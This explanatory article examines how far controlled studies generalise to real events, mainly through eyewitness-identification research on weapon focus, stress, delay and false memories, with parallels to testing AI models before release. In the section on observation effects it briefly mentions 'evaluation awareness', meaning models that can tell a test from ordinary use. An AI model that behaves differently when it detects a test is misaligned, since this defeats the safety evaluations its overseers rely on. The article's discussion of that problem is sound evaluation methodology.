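# Whether laboratory findings can represent real-world events in expert testimony and AI safety evaluation

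## What it means for a controlled study to represent a real event

In a controlled study, researchers set the conditions, change one thing and record what follows. They might show one group a film of a robber with a gun and another group the same film without the gun, then ask everyone to pick the robber from a set of photographs. Or they might send an AI model several thousand prepared requests and count the harmful replies. Courts, companies and regulators want these results because they imply something about events that nobody controlled. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1930s about when that inference is sound, and the vocabulary of "validity" comes largely from their arguments.

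Psychologists who testify in court and companies that test AI models both reason from behaviour under test conditions to behaviour outside them. A psychologist may tell a jury that a weapon impairs a witness's memory for the face of the person holding it. That claim rests on many experiments, but the jury has to decide about one past robbery and one witness who picked out the defendant. Similarly, a company may announce that its new AI model is safe to release because it passed the company's tests. The company knows how the model answered the test prompts, but its customers want to know how the model will behave in the many things they will use it for after release.

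### From the study to the setting to the event

That reasoning has three steps, and people often take all of them in one sentence.

The effect has to be real within the study. If the film with the gun was also darker than the film without it, the lighting may have caused the difference in results. Experimenters can prevent most of these problems by assigning participants at random, matching the films and recruiting enough participants, and they are good at using these methods.

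For a controlled study to represent a real event, its effect must also hold in the target setting, meaning the whole class of events somebody wants to know about, such as street robberies in one city. The experiment alone cannot establish this, because an effect that is firmly established in the laboratory can disappear when people are frightened or have ten minutes to study a face.

Finally, the effect has to apply to the particular event. Even if weapons impair memory in street robberies on average, the gun may not have distracted the witness in court. Flowe, Finklea and Ebbesen argue in *Limitations of Expert Psychology Testimony on Eyewitness Identification* (2009) that psychologists can establish how a given line-up procedure changes identification rates over many cases, but cannot say whether a given factor affected a particular witness. Legal scholars call this problem inference from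 groups to individuals. AI developers can often avoid it because their claims are about millions of conversations taken together, but it remains a problem for an investigator who wants to know why a model gave one user dangerous advice.

### Four kinds of validity

*Internal validity* concerns whether, within the study itself, the result was caused by what the researchers varied or by something else. Trials that compare people working with and without an AI system face particular threats to it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, lists among them control-group participants who secretly use an AI model and developers who update the model partway through the trial.

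*External validity* is whether a result holds for other people, settings, versions of the cause and measures of the outcome.

*Ecological validity* is how closely a study's conditions resemble those of the setting it is meant to inform. A theft staged live has more of it than one shown in slides. Many writers use the term more loosely, with consequences described below.

*Construct validity* is whether a measure captures the property it is named for. A test labeled "harmlessness" may measure how readily a model refuses requests that contain alarming words. In a trial of AI assistance, graders may give higher marks to fluent, wordy answers, and the researchers may report an improvement in reasoning that did not occur.

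The best-known list of four types of validity differs slightly from this one. William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell, whose 2002 textbook the AI trial guidelines adopt as their framework, include statistical conclusion validity instead of a separate entry for ecological validity. Statistical conclusion validity concerns whether the data are good enough to support any claim of an effect, including whether the sample was large enough, the measure reliable and the analysis fixed in advance.

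Most usefully, they break up the vague worry that "the laboratory is not the real world" by asking whether a causal relationship holds across variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. It may hold across one kind of variation but not another.

In the weapon experiments, the persons might be students instead of shop assistants, the setting a quiet room instead of a street at night, and the treatment a gun on a screen instead of a gun pointed at the witness. Flowe and colleagues emphasize the difference in treatment. They argue that the word "stress", for example, covers whatever procedure an experimenter used to produce it, and that stress on the street may accompany other things, such as standing nearer to the attacker and so seeing him better. An expert who matches a laboratory variable to a feature of a case because both have the same name may be matching two different causes.

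A study should measure the outcome that matters in the real event, which is easy to overlook. An experimenter can measure how often witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up that contains him, or how often they pick someone from a line-up that does not. If the defence says that the police put an innocent man in the line-up, only the second measure bears on the case. Flowe and colleagues point out that the factors that lead witnesses to miss the culprit may differ from those that lead them to pick an innocent person.

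In a test of an AI model, the persons are testers rather than the public, and the setting is a bare test program rather than a product with access to email and files. The treatment is the model itself, which keeps changing. The trial guidelines therefore advise readers to treat a single study as information about one combination of model, users and task.

### What someone may want to carry over

"Does it generalise?" has no answer until someone says what is supposed to generalise. There are at least five candidates.

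The most modest claim a controlled study can support is that something *can* happen. One sound experiment in which people confidently picked the wrong face refutes the claim that confident witnesses are never wrong. The study needs little beyond internal and construct validity. Similarly, an AI test in which a model writes working attack code shows that the model can do it. But repeated failures don't show that a model can't, because one that did not write attack code in a thousand attempts may do so on the next, or for a user who writes a better prompt.

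A claim about *direction*, such as "weapons make face memory worse", is much stronger, because the effect must keep its sign across the conditions that matter in the target setting. An average can hide a reversal, with most people doing worse and some doing better. Direction also depends on a comparison that speakers tend to leave out. Flowe and colleagues complain that experts confuse a factor with a level of it, saying "stress impairs memory" when an experiment has found only that a certain amount and type of stress lowers performance against a certain baseline.

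Representing the *size* of an effect is a stricter requirement than representing its direction, because a factor can work in the same direction everywhere but matter a great deal in one place and hardly at all in another. Research on weapons shows this pattern. Flowe and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that found a correlation of 0.09 between the presence of a weapon and line-up performance, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of all witnesses saw a weapon and half of all identifications were correct, the two groups would differ by about nine percentage points. The correlation for biased line-up instructions was 0.38 when the culprit was absent. An expert could truthfully tell a jury that both factors have an effect without conveying that one effect is several times larger than the other.

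Claims about *frequency* require a different kind of evidence. An experiment alone cannot show how often witnesses to armed robberies identify the wrong person, because the experimenter decided how many participants would see a gun and how many line-ups would contain the culprit. The real-world proportions, called base rates, have to be counted in actual cases. AI developers have the same difficulty. Testers rightly load their prompts with attacks and trick questions, so the failure rate on the test is not the failure rate in use. "Safe because it passed" is mostly a claim that serious harm will be rare enough, but it rests on tests designed to find out what can happen.

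A claim about *mechanism* does not belong on this ladder. A researcher may want to apply an explanation to real events, for instance that a gun draws a witness's eyes and leaves less time to look at the face. The experiments that support this explanation can look nothing like a robbery, as long as they distinguish it from its rivals. The researcher also needs a reason to think that the same process operates in the target setting. The researcher can then use the mechanism to predict where the effect should be strong and where it should weaken, but cannot estimate its size or frequency without figures from that setting.

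### The quarrel over everyday memory

Memory researchers argued publicly about these questions for about two decades, beginning in 1978, when the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser told the first International Conference on Practical Aspects of Memory that a century of laboratory work had produced little of value. Kvavilashvili and Ellis, in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research* (2004), divide his criticism into three claims. The first is that the established laws were so obvious that a child in kindergarten would know them. The second is that researchers had neglected whatever was interesting or socially important, such as why people forget appointments or lose memories of their early childhood. The third is that laboratory findings were unlikely to generalise because experimenters used artificial settings and materials, such as lists of unrelated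 words, that have few counterparts in everyday life.

Banaji and Crowder replied eleven years later in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory* (1989), which opens with a fable about an "everyday chemistry movement" whose members want to study rising dough and rusting armour instead of test tubes. They classify studies by how lifelike the method is and how widely the conclusions hold. Everyone agrees that lifelike methods with general conclusions are best and that contrived methods with conclusions that don't generalise are worst. The dispute is about the two mixed cases, where Banaji and Crowder firmly prefer contrived methods with general conclusions over lifelike methods without them.

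Banaji and Crowder's argument relies heavily on examples. In one naturalistic study, a researcher interviewed people who had been in or witnessed real traffic accidents, and related their accounts to their stereotypes about drivers. The researcher measured the stereotypes only after the accident, so the accident may have shaped them. Only 13 of 500 cases were usable, and nobody knew what each person had seen. In another study, a psychologist kept records during a 47-day bicycle tour of Scandinavia and tested his wife about three months later on how often 27 kinds of event had occurred. She did better than people who had not been on the trip. Banaji and Crowder reasonably question whether anyone learned anything from that result.

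They contrast this with a 1975 laboratory finding that people can hold fewer words in mind when the words take longer to say. Two other researchers noticed that Welsh names for digits take longer to say than English ones. They predicted that Welsh-speaking children would score lower than English children only on the digit-memory part of intelligence tests, and confirmed this in the field.

This is a good result, but it proves slightly less than Banaji and Crowder want it to. The laboratory work made the prediction possible, and testing it on schoolchildren showed that it was true. Nobody could have known from the original experiment alone that its finding would generalise widely. Banaji and Crowder partly concede this when they write that researchers must test such applications "assiduously". Their argument succeeds against the idea that a lifelike method guarantees a general conclusion,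 but it gives no way to tell which findings from artificial settings will generalise before they are tested outside the laboratory.

Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that critics who call an experiment unrepresentative often mistake its purpose. Many experimenters are testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, not trying to predict life outside it. Mook's best example is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which could choose between a wire "mother" with a rubber nipple and a cylinder covered in terry cloth. The monkeys preferred the cloth, so Harlow rejected the theory that infants become attached to their mothers merely because mothers relieve hunger. He was not claiming that wild monkeys would prefer terry cloth, so it did not matter that they never meet either object.

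By Mook's own account, this does not help the expert and the developer very much. In a passage that Flowe and colleagues quote, he grants that some researchers want to predict real-life behaviour directly from their findings. He calls that "perfectly legitimate" but says that they then have to face the problem of external validity. The same applies to an expert who cites weapon experiments to cast doubt on an identification and to a company that cites test scores as grounds for release.

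Mitchell (2012) lists an indirect argument among the usual answers to doubts about external validity. It holds that even a very artificial study can advance a theory, which then explains behaviour outside the laboratory. This is a respectable argument, but anyone who relies on it must still show that the theory's conditions were met on the night of the robbery.

Another common answer is to check whether laboratory effects hold in the field. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared laboratory and field research on 38 topics, drawn from 21 meta-analyses, and found a lot of agreement. That is a decent reason to start out trusting the direction of a well-replicated laboratory effect, but a weaker reason to trust any particular effect that nobody has checked in the field, since topics with enough field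 studies to compare may not be typical.

### Two meanings of "ecological validity"

Kvavilashvili and Ellis think that much of the dispute came from confusion, and that Banaji and Crowder refuted a position no one still held. Neisser never proposed to abandon the laboratory. In 1976 he wrote that he wanted experimenters to study variables that matter in ordinary life, not only those that are easy to manage, and by 1988 he was praising the renewed vigour of laboratory research.

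The term "ecological validity" has caused confusion because it combines two ideas, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis distinguish. One is representativeness, or how closely the task, materials and situation correspond to everyday life. The other is generalisability, or whether the finding explains what happens there. Current reference works still combine the two, although a study can have one without the other. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Ecological Validity*, for example, defines the term as the degree to which a research context "is indicative of, or can be generalized to" real-world environments.

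How closely a study resembles everyday life does not determine how much we can learn from it. In 1897 the psychologist Adolf Jost had people learn nonsense syllables, with 24 repetitions either spread over twelve days or packed into three. Recall was three times better when the repetitions were spread over twelve days. The task was very unlike everyday learning, yet later researchers found that spacing also helps children learn spelling and multiplication, students learn from statistics lectures, and post office workers learn to type postcodes. Other researchers have asked people to post a card or make a telephone call on a set date during their ordinary lives. This task is very lifelike, but it tells us little about memory if the participants wrote the date on a calendar.

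Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that generalisability matters more than resemblance, and that once this is clear, "ecological validity" hardly differs from external validity. They wonder whether psychologists should have revived the term in the 1970s. It does less harm when it means only resemblance and "external validity" means whether the result holds elsewhere. Resemblance is then evidence about external validity, though often weak evidence. It is still useful because, as Kvavilashvili and Ellis say, few researchers have tried to replicate artificial experiments in real life. Where nobody has, similarity of conditions may be most of the evidence available.

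Laboratory and everyday findings can also appear to conflict because the studies used different measures or gave people different options. In everyday studies, people often did better when they recalled things freely than when they chose among given answers, while laboratory researchers usually found the reverse. Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith noticed in 1994 that laboratory researchers scored how much of the material a person got right, while everyday-memory researchers scored what share of the person's answers was right. People recalling freely could also stay silent when unsure, whereas the choice tests usually forced an answer. When Koriat and Goldsmith varied these features separately, they produced the "real-life" pattern in a laboratory, which showed that the difference came from the outcome measure and the freedom to stay silent, not the location.

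### Reweighting a result for a different setting

When researchers know how a study differs from the target setting, they can sometimes correct for it. The basic formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here *y* is the outcome, such as a correct identification, and *x* is the cause, such as the presence of a weapon. do(x) means that someone sets *x*, as an experimenter does, rather than just observing it. The letter *z* stands for the background conditions that change the effect, such as how long the witness saw the culprit. *P* is a probability in the study, and *P\** is a probability in the target setting. Σ_z means "add up over every value of *z*". The researcher takes the study's result for each background condition, weights it by how common that condition is in the target setting, and adds the weighted results. Statisticians have long used the same arithmetic to compare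 death rates between populations with different age distributions. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim worked out when this arithmetic is justified for causal effects, and they call the formula a transport formula.

An invented example shows how much can turn on the weights. None of these numbers comes from a real study.

| Exposure to the culprit | Correct, no weapon | Correct, weapon | Loss | Share in the laboratory | Share in real cases |
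|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 80% | 35% |
| Long | 80% | 75% | 5 points | 20% | 65% |

In the laboratory, a weapon lowers accuracy by an average of 0.80 × 20 + 0.20 × 5 = 17 points. In the real cases, accuracy is 0.35 × 60 + 0.65 × 80 = 73% without a weapon and 0.35 × 40 + 0.65 × 75 = 62.75% with one, a loss of 10.25 points. An expert who told the jury "17 points" would therefore overstate the effect in cases like these by more than half, even though the experimenters made no mistake and the effect has the same direction in every row.

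Even here, the results can't show how the weapon affected a particular witness. Suppose the witness had only a short look, and that among 100 such people, 60 would be right without a weapon and 40 with one. The weapon could have caused 20 people to make mistakes and changed nothing else. It could also have caused all 60 to make mistakes while sharpening the attention of the other 40, who would otherwise have been wrong. Both possibilities fit the totals, and researchers can't tell which is correct because they can't observe the same witness in the same robbery both with and without a weapon.

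The formula also makes the strong assumption that *z* contains every relevant difference between the study and the target setting. Two witnesses with the same *z* must have the same chance of being right, whether they were in a laboratory or a shop. If fear changes how a weapon affects accuracy, and robbery victims feel a fear that people watching a film do not, a table that lists only exposure time will give a precise but wrong answer.

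Adding fear to *z* may not help, because the study must also contain some cases at each value of *z* that occurs outside the laboratory. Even exposure time may not meet this requirement. Flowe and colleagues found a median exposure of 45 seconds in the published weapon experiments, and a maximum of four minutes. In San Diego police files, they estimated a median of five minutes for robberies and ten for assaults and rapes. They acknowledge that statements in case files are a rough guide to duration. But if the estimates are near the truth, more than half of those robberies lasted longer than any exposure in the experiments, so an expert has no comparable laboratory cases to reweight and can only extrapolate.

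An AI developer can do the same calculation with types of request instead of exposure times. Before release, though, the developer has to guess what users will ask, and any type of request that no tester thought of will be missing from the table.

### When people know that someone is watching

Unlike people in a real event, participants in a study nearly always know that they are being studied. The *Hawthorne effect* is a change in behaviour that comes from being observed. It is named after Western Electric's Hawthorne works, near Chicago, where investigators in the 1920s and 1930s altered lighting, rest breaks and hours, and output seemed to rise almost whatever they did. Later analysts have disputed how far the data support this. *Demand characteristics* are the cues from which participants work out what the researchers hope to find, and some participants then act to produce that result.

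Kvavilashvili and Ellis give the example of a 1990 laboratory study by W. Gerrod Parrott and John Sabini. Researchers working in natural settings had found that people tend to recall memories at odds with their present mood. Parrott and Sabini reproduced this pattern, but only when participants did not suspect that the procedure was meant to influence their mood.

Looking realistic does little to ensure that a study represents a real event. Berkowitz and Donnerstein, in *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), argued that whether findings generalise depends on the meaning participants give to the situation and to their own actions. On that view, an elaborate staged crime can fail to represent a real one if participants treat it as a test. A task in a bare room can work well if they understand it as they would elsewhere.

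Reweighting the sample cannot correct for participants' knowledge that they are being studied, because they all have that knowledge and almost nobody outside the study does. Researchers have to vary what participants know, either by observing people who are unaware of the study or by disguising its purpose. AI developers have begun to face a similar problem, which they call evaluation awareness. Some models can distinguish a test from ordinary use, or produce output stating that they can.

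## Eyewitness experiments and how their conditions compare with crimes

In a standard eyewitness experiment, participants watch a staged crime, either on film or live. After a delay, usually of minutes and occasionally of days, they look at a line-up and say whether it includes the person they saw. In the United States, a line-up usually consists of six photographs, one of the suspect and five of *fillers*, people who the police or the researchers already know are innocent.

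The researchers put the culprit in some line-ups and an innocent stand-in in others, so they can score every answer.

| The witness picks | Culprit in the line-up | Culprit not in the line-up |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect | Correct identification | False identification |
| A filler | Error | Error |
| Nobody | Missed culprit | Correct rejection |

Detectives can score only the middle row. When a real witness picks the suspect, detectives don't know which column applies, and that is often the question at trial. According to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), part of a manual on scientific evidence for American judges, ground truth is the most valuable feature of these experiments.

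Researchers who know who the culprit is can calculate what share of identifications are correct, but that share depends on how many line-ups contain the culprit. Suppose that 60% of witnesses pick the culprit when he is there and 10% pick the innocent suspect when he is not. If 100 of 200 line-ups contain the culprit, witnesses make 60 correct identifications and 10 false ones, so 86% are correct. If only 40 of the 200 contain him, they make 24 correct identifications and 16 false ones, so the share falls to 60% even though the witnesses are no less accurate. Differences between groups, such as people who saw a gun and people who did not, are more informative, provided both groups get the same mix of line-ups.

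In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the factors that researchers vary into two classes. *Estimator variables* are those the justice system cannot control, such as distance, lighting and stress. *System variables* are those it can control, such as the choice of fillers, the instructions to the witness and whether the officer running the line-up knows who the suspect is. Police can use research on system variables to change their procedures. With estimator variables, a court can only estimate afterwards how good the witness's view and memory were. *Identifying the Culprit* (National Research Council, 2014) reported that researchers had studied estimator variables almost entirely in laboratories, because they are harder to measure in the field.

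### Weapons and faces of another race

*Weapon focus* is a decline in memory for a person or scene when a weapon is present. Steblay's *Meta-Analytic Review of the Weapon Focus Effect* (1992) pooled 19 tests with 2,082 participants. It found that seeing a weapon moderately reduced how accurately people remembered features such as the face and clothing (an effect of 0.55), but only slightly reduced their accuracy in line-up identification (0.13). Flowe and colleagues took their correlation of 0.09 from this review. A juror who hears that weapons "impair memory" may assume the larger effect even when the case depends on a line-up identification.

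*Of guns and geese* (Fawcett, Russell and colleagues, 2013) reported a larger overall effect, *g* = 0.53, so average scores with and without a weapon were about half a standard deviation apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average person who saw no weapon would do better than about 70% of those who saw one. This overall figure does not show how much a weapon changes line-up choices in particular.

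Fawcett and colleagues also report that the effect did not depend on whether the event took place in a laboratory, a simulation or the real world. The National Research Council, describing the same review, says the effect was slight in actual crimes, slightly larger in laboratories and largest in simulations. Both descriptions could be right if the averages differed but the differences were not statistically significant. In that case, the review gives little support for any claim about how the effect in laboratories compares with the effect in actual crimes.

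Researchers also disagree about whether weapon focus occurs because a weapon frightens people and narrows their attention, or because it is out of place and draws their attention. The difference matters in court because a witness who expected to see a gun might be less distracted by it. Fawcett, Peace and Greve (2016), in *Looking down the barrel of a gun*, concluded that weapon focus is robust enough to guide practice, provided that people consider the circumstances of the crime, especially what the witness expected. The culprit's appearance can matter too. In one laboratory study that the National Research Council describes, a weapon made it harder to tell the culprit from innocent people only when the culprit had no distinctive facial feature.

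The *own-race bias*, or cross-race effect, is people's greater difficulty in recognising faces of a race other than their own. *A Sample of Witness, Crime, and Perpetrator Characteristics Affecting Eyewitness Identification Accuracy* gives pooled figures from studies with nearly 5,000 participants. They were 1.4 times more likely to correctly identify a face of their own race, and 1.56 times more likely to falsely identify a new face of another race. The second ratio is more relevant when a defendant claims mistaken identity, but it does not show how often such errors occur, and the risk may still be small.

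The National Academies cite a study that found own-race bias outside the laboratory, in an ordinary setting with no crime. Psychologists are less sure why the bias occurs. According to Flowe and colleagues, the most widely supported explanation is that people who have had little contact with other races are less practised at telling their faces apart. If this is right, a witness's race is only a proxy for that experience. An expert cannot test how much experience a particular witness has had, and nobody has established how much is enough.

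### Viewing conditions and delay

In the meta-analyses that the National Research Council reviewed, people who saw a face for longer tended to make more correct identifications and fewer false ones. However, the main review of exposure time did not define its principal measure of effect size, so the council's committee had to infer what it meant.

One study cited by the National Academies claimed that eyewitness accuracy falls by about half as the viewing distance grows from 3 to 20 metres. Another proposed, as a rule of thumb, accepting identifications only if they were made within 15 metres and in light brighter than 15 lux, roughly twilight. These limits come partly from the eye itself, which makes it easier to believe that they apply outside the laboratory.

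Delay generally makes identification worse, and people forget an unfamiliar face fastest soon after seeing it. The main meta-analysis, by Kenneth Deffenbacher and colleagues in 2008, found that correct identification was less likely after longer delays, although more than 20 of its studies found no significant effect.

The two official reviews disagree about what a court can do with this result. The National Academies call it promising that Deffenbacher and colleagues offer to estimate how much of a witness's memory remained at the line-up, and even the probability that the witness was right. The National Research Council says that the same meta-analysis could not specify the shape of the forgetting curve. Calculating how much memory remains after nine days requires both that shape and the initial strength of the memory, which depends on attention, distance and other circumstances of the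 crime. For now, it is much safer to tell a jury that memory is usually worse after a longer delay than to give a percentage.

### Stress

Stress is the hardest of these variables to study because no ethics board would let researchers frighten participants as badly as an armed robber might. Deffenbacher and colleagues pooled the available experiments in 2004 and found some support for the view that high stress impairs memory and identification. The effects were small and varied widely between studies. The team suggested that the effects were small because many of the experiments had produced only modest stress.

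Participants under stress made more errors than others when they answered specific questions, but not when they described the event in their own words. Flowe and colleagues point out that field research suggests police interviews usually resemble free description more than specific questioning. If so, stress increased errors only in the condition less typical of police interviews.

The line-up results were also uneven. Stress led people to pick more fillers when the culprit was present, but Flowe and colleagues report that it had no effect when he was absent. The National Academies nevertheless conclude that if a court can infer stress or fear from the circumstances of a crime, any eyewitness testimony will be "of questionable accuracy". This conclusion is much stronger than the pooled results support, although those results come mostly from people who were not very frightened.

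A few researchers have studied people who were more frightened. In a study published in 2009, Tim Valentine and Jan Mesout tested visitors to the Horror Labyrinth of the London Dungeon, a tourist attraction. Of the visitors with low anxiety, 75% identified the right person, compared with 18% of those with high anxiety. But the researchers compared people who reacted differently to the same place, so the anxious visitors may also have looked around less or differed in other ways that affect memory for faces.

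In a 2013 study, Charles Morgan and colleagues tested the memories of more than 850 active-duty personnel at military survival schools, where participants undergo isolation and aggressive interrogation in a mock prisoner-of-war camp. The stress was far greater than in an ordinary laboratory. The researchers introduced misleading details afterwards, including details about who the interrogator was. This misinformation affected how accurately participants identified people, even though their training might have seemed likely to protect them. The result mainly shows that memories formed under such stress remain easy to alter. It does not show how much the stress itself damaged memory.

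The National Research Council also cites two earlier papers by Morgan and colleagues. The 2004 paper is about memory for people encountered during intense stress. In the 2007 paper, people who scored higher on a standard recognition test also tended to make more accurate identifications, which suggests that witnesses differ in ability before any stress begins.

The council also found that none of the meta-analyses it examined on all these factors met all current standards for such reviews, and few met most of them. Researchers knew a fair amount about the separate effects of weapons, delay and race, but they had not systematically studied how such variables interact, even though a single robbery may involve all three.

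### Laboratory conditions beside police files

Flowe and colleagues recorded the conditions of 290 eyewitness identification experiments published between 1975 and 2006. The person to be identified appeared on video in 44% of them, in a photograph in 11%, in a sequence of slides in 7%, and live in a laboratory, classroom or natural setting in the other 38%. In 41% of the experiments there was no crime. For example, some participants memorised a photograph or tried to identify a customer they had dealt with. The crime was theft in 32% of the experiments, robbery in 20%, assault in 1% and rape in less than 1%. In 68% of the experiments, all the participants were college students.

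In summary, Flowe and colleagues write that researchers most commonly show college students videos of non-criminal activities. That description combines the most common type of participant, event and medium, each counted separately, so far fewer studies may fit it than it suggests. But clearly few of the experiments show violent crime, which matters because courts hear about them in cases of robbery, assault and rape.

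They also compared exposure times and delays in laboratory studies with those in 721 rape, robbery and assault cases, chosen at random from San Diego police files that involved line-up identifications. The laboratory figures come from the published studies included in three earlier meta-analyses, not from the 290 experiments. One of these meta-analyses compared line-ups that show everyone together with those that show one person at a time.

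| Source | Median exposure | Range of exposures | Median delay | Range of delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon experiments | 45 seconds | 18 seconds to 4 minutes | 20 minutes | None to 36 days |
| Cross-race experiments | 3 seconds | 0.12 seconds to 4 minutes | 2 minutes | None to 21 days |
| Line-up format experiments | 1 minute 15 seconds | 4.5 seconds to 6 minutes | 15 minutes | None to 7 days |
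| Robbery cases | 5 minutes | 15 seconds to 7.5 hours | 5.3 days | 1 to 44 days |
| Rape cases | 10 minutes | 30 seconds to 120 hours | 3 days | 1 to 72 days |
| Assault cases | 10 minutes | 4.8 seconds to 9 hours | 18 days | 1 to 90 days |

Experiments differ from real crimes much more in the delay before the line-up than in how long the witness sees the culprit. The median robbery witness saw the culprit for between six and seven times as long as the median participant in a weapon experiment, but waited about 380 times as long for the line-up. Forgetting slows down over time, so the longer wait does not cause 380 times as much forgetting. Still, many experiments test memory in the first minutes, when it is changing fastest, while police test it days later.

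The exposure times in the police files may be inaccurate, since the National Academies warn that witnesses rarely judge durations accurately. As a check, Flowe and colleagues used a 2001 study that compared witnesses' statements with closed-circuit recordings of real crimes. Exposure in those recordings averaged 1 minute 27 seconds, with a median of 1 minute 20 seconds and a maximum of 3 minutes 45 seconds. Flowe and colleagues call this long by laboratory standards. It is longer than in most weapon experiments, but the median is almost the same as in the line-up format experiments, and the longest exposure is within the range that weapon researchers have used.

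The National Academies also cite an estimate that more than a third of eyewitness reports are based on a view of less than a minute. The recordings show that the gap in exposure time between experiments and crimes could be much smaller than the police files suggest, but the San Diego estimates may still be right, because cameras may miss part of an encounter and crimes committed in front of them may be unusually short. The delay between the crime and the line-up is easier to establish, because police normally record both dates.

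Later work broadly supports the comparison. In *Testing the reflection assumption*, Flowe, Carline and Karoğlu (2018) compared 309 laboratory studies with 721 felony cases from a large American district. Exposure and delay were significantly longer in the cases, and weapons and violence were more common. The racial mix of witnesses also differed. The San Diego sample also had 721 cases, so this looks like a fuller analysis of the same files rather than a check in another city.

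The 2018 comparison also found that *show-ups* were more common in real cases. In a show-up, police present a single suspect to the witness, usually near the scene and soon after the crime. The witness's memory is fresh, but seeing only one person may lead the witness to infer that the police think they have the culprit. Results from six-photograph line-ups therefore may not apply to show-ups. In *Eyewitness Confidence in Showups*, Amendola, Mickes and colleagues (2025) paired a laboratory experiment with a field study of this procedure, which lets researchers ask the same question in both settings.

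Laboratory researchers also normally question each participant once, whereas police may question a witness right after the crime and several more times before the line-up. In a 1998 experiment by Ebbe Ebbesen and Cynthia Rienick, people questioned repeatedly during the delay did not show the usual forgetting. Researchers also give every participant a line-up, while in the San Diego files only about half the witnesses in a case received one. If police choose the witnesses who had the best view, or witnesses with poor memories decline to take part, those who see a line-up may be better witnesses than average.

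### Do laboratories show witnesses at their best?

Many psychologists accept that experiments differ from crimes but think the differences strengthen their case. They argue that laboratory participants are mostly young, alert and under no threat, so if even they make mistakes, real witnesses must do worse. In 2003, the memory researcher Elizabeth Loftus suggested that laboratory experiments may overestimate memory, citing a study in which people who watched a video remembered more, and more accurately, than people who saw live events. Geoffrey Loftus adds that a victim has to attend to danger, escape routes and injuries, which leaves less attention for the culprit's face.

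People making this argument can easily confuse two claims: that real witnesses are less accurate overall, and that a given factor, such as a weapon, reduces accuracy more outside the laboratory. An expert who testifies about weapon focus needs the second claim, which can be false even if the first is true. Suppose a weapon lowers accuracy from 80% to 70% in an experiment and from 50% to 47% in real crimes. The real witnesses are less accurate with or without a weapon, but the weapon lowers their accuracy by only 3 percentage points, compared with 10 in the experiment.

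The National Academies say that laboratory studies "may significantly underestimate" the weapon effect because a weapon in a laboratory poses little threat. Some evidence supports this. Fawcett and colleagues found that threat changes the effect, and the National Research Council reports that the effect was larger in threatening scenarios.

Flowe and colleagues reply that nobody knows whether laboratory experiments overstate or understate effects, because background conditions may interact with the factor under study. The weapon research also supports them. According to the National Research Council, the review that found larger effects under threat also found smaller effects after longer delays. A robbery involves more threat than an experiment, which should make the effect larger, and a delay of days instead of minutes, which should make it smaller. Researchers would have to vary both together,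 at realistic levels, to learn which has the greater influence.

The same problem arises with the own-race bias, which is larger when people see a face only briefly. The median exposure in the experiments was three seconds, which suggests that they exaggerate the bias for a witness who saw the face for several minutes. But cross-race errors also increase with delay, and the median delay was two minutes, which suggests that the experiments understate the bias for a witness who tries to identify someone a week later.

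Flowe and colleagues make the stronger argument. They argue that psychologists have assumed, without measuring it, that real witnesses are less accurate than participants in experiments. They do not claim that real witnesses are more accurate. An expert can properly tell a jury that weapons impaired identification in experiments and that real danger might make the effect worse, but has no grounds for presenting the effect measured in the laboratory as a minimum.

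John Yuille, a Canadian psychologist who studied witnesses to real crimes, raised the more basic objection that this research examines "laboratory witnesses" and that psychologists have to study actual witnesses to learn about them. Cutshall and Yuille (1989), in *Field Studies of Eyewitness Memory of Actual Crimes*, questioned the ecological validity of much laboratory work on similar grounds. On this view, longer films and delays would not solve the problem, because participants would still know that nobody had been hurt and nobody would go to prison.

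Yuille's objection is stronger for some variables, such as stress, than for others, such as distance. A face 40 metres away is blurred whether or not the person has just committed a crime, so experiments on distance can be useful without recreating the crime. Researchers studying stress want to measure the effects of danger, but participants who feel safe cannot show those effects.

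## Experiments that implant false memories

The experiments described so far measured how well witnesses remembered an event they had seen. In some trials, however, the dispute is over whether the event happened at all. In the 1990s, clinicians and memory researchers argued bitterly about adults who came to remember childhood abuse during therapy. Researchers already knew that misleading information could change a detail in someone's memory, such as whether a road sign said "stop" or "yield". Some suspected that therapists were unwittingly creating memories of whole events, but no experiment had shown that this was possible.

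### The "lost in the mall" procedure

Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published the first such experiment in 1995. They studied 24 people, each paired with a parent or older sibling. The relative described three real events from the participant's early childhood and confirmed that the participant had not been lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. The researchers then wrote a fourth, false story in which the participant was lost in a mall at that age for a long time, cried, was helped by an elderly woman and rejoined the family. To make the story convincing, they included a shop the family really used and the people who usually went along.

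Each participant received a booklet of the four stories, all supposedly from the relative, and wrote down what they remembered of each. The researchers interviewed participants twice over the following weeks, asking for more detail each time. Finally, they told participants that one story was false and asked them to guess which.

The researchers judged that six of the 24 participants (25%) had a full or partial memory of being lost. Participants remembered 68% of the true events, and 79% of participants correctly guessed which story was false.

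The study had so few participants that the 95% confidence interval for the 25% figure runs from about 10% to 47%. Loftus and Pickrell said they could not estimate what share of people could be misled this way. They offered the study as an "existence proof", meaning evidence that it can happen. Expert witnesses have cited the study ever since, including at the trial of the film producer Harvey Weinstein.

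Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the experiment in Ireland with 123 participants. They also published their data and defined full and partial memories, which the 1995 paper did not do. They counted 18 participants as having a false memory after the booklet, 24 after the first interview and 43 (35%) after the second. They suggest that the number rose because their interviewers encouraged people to imagine and speculate when they could not remember. In *Unringing the bell*, a follow-up of the same participants, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) quote one who was still inclined to believe the story after learning that it was false, because "we've spent so much time talking about this memory".

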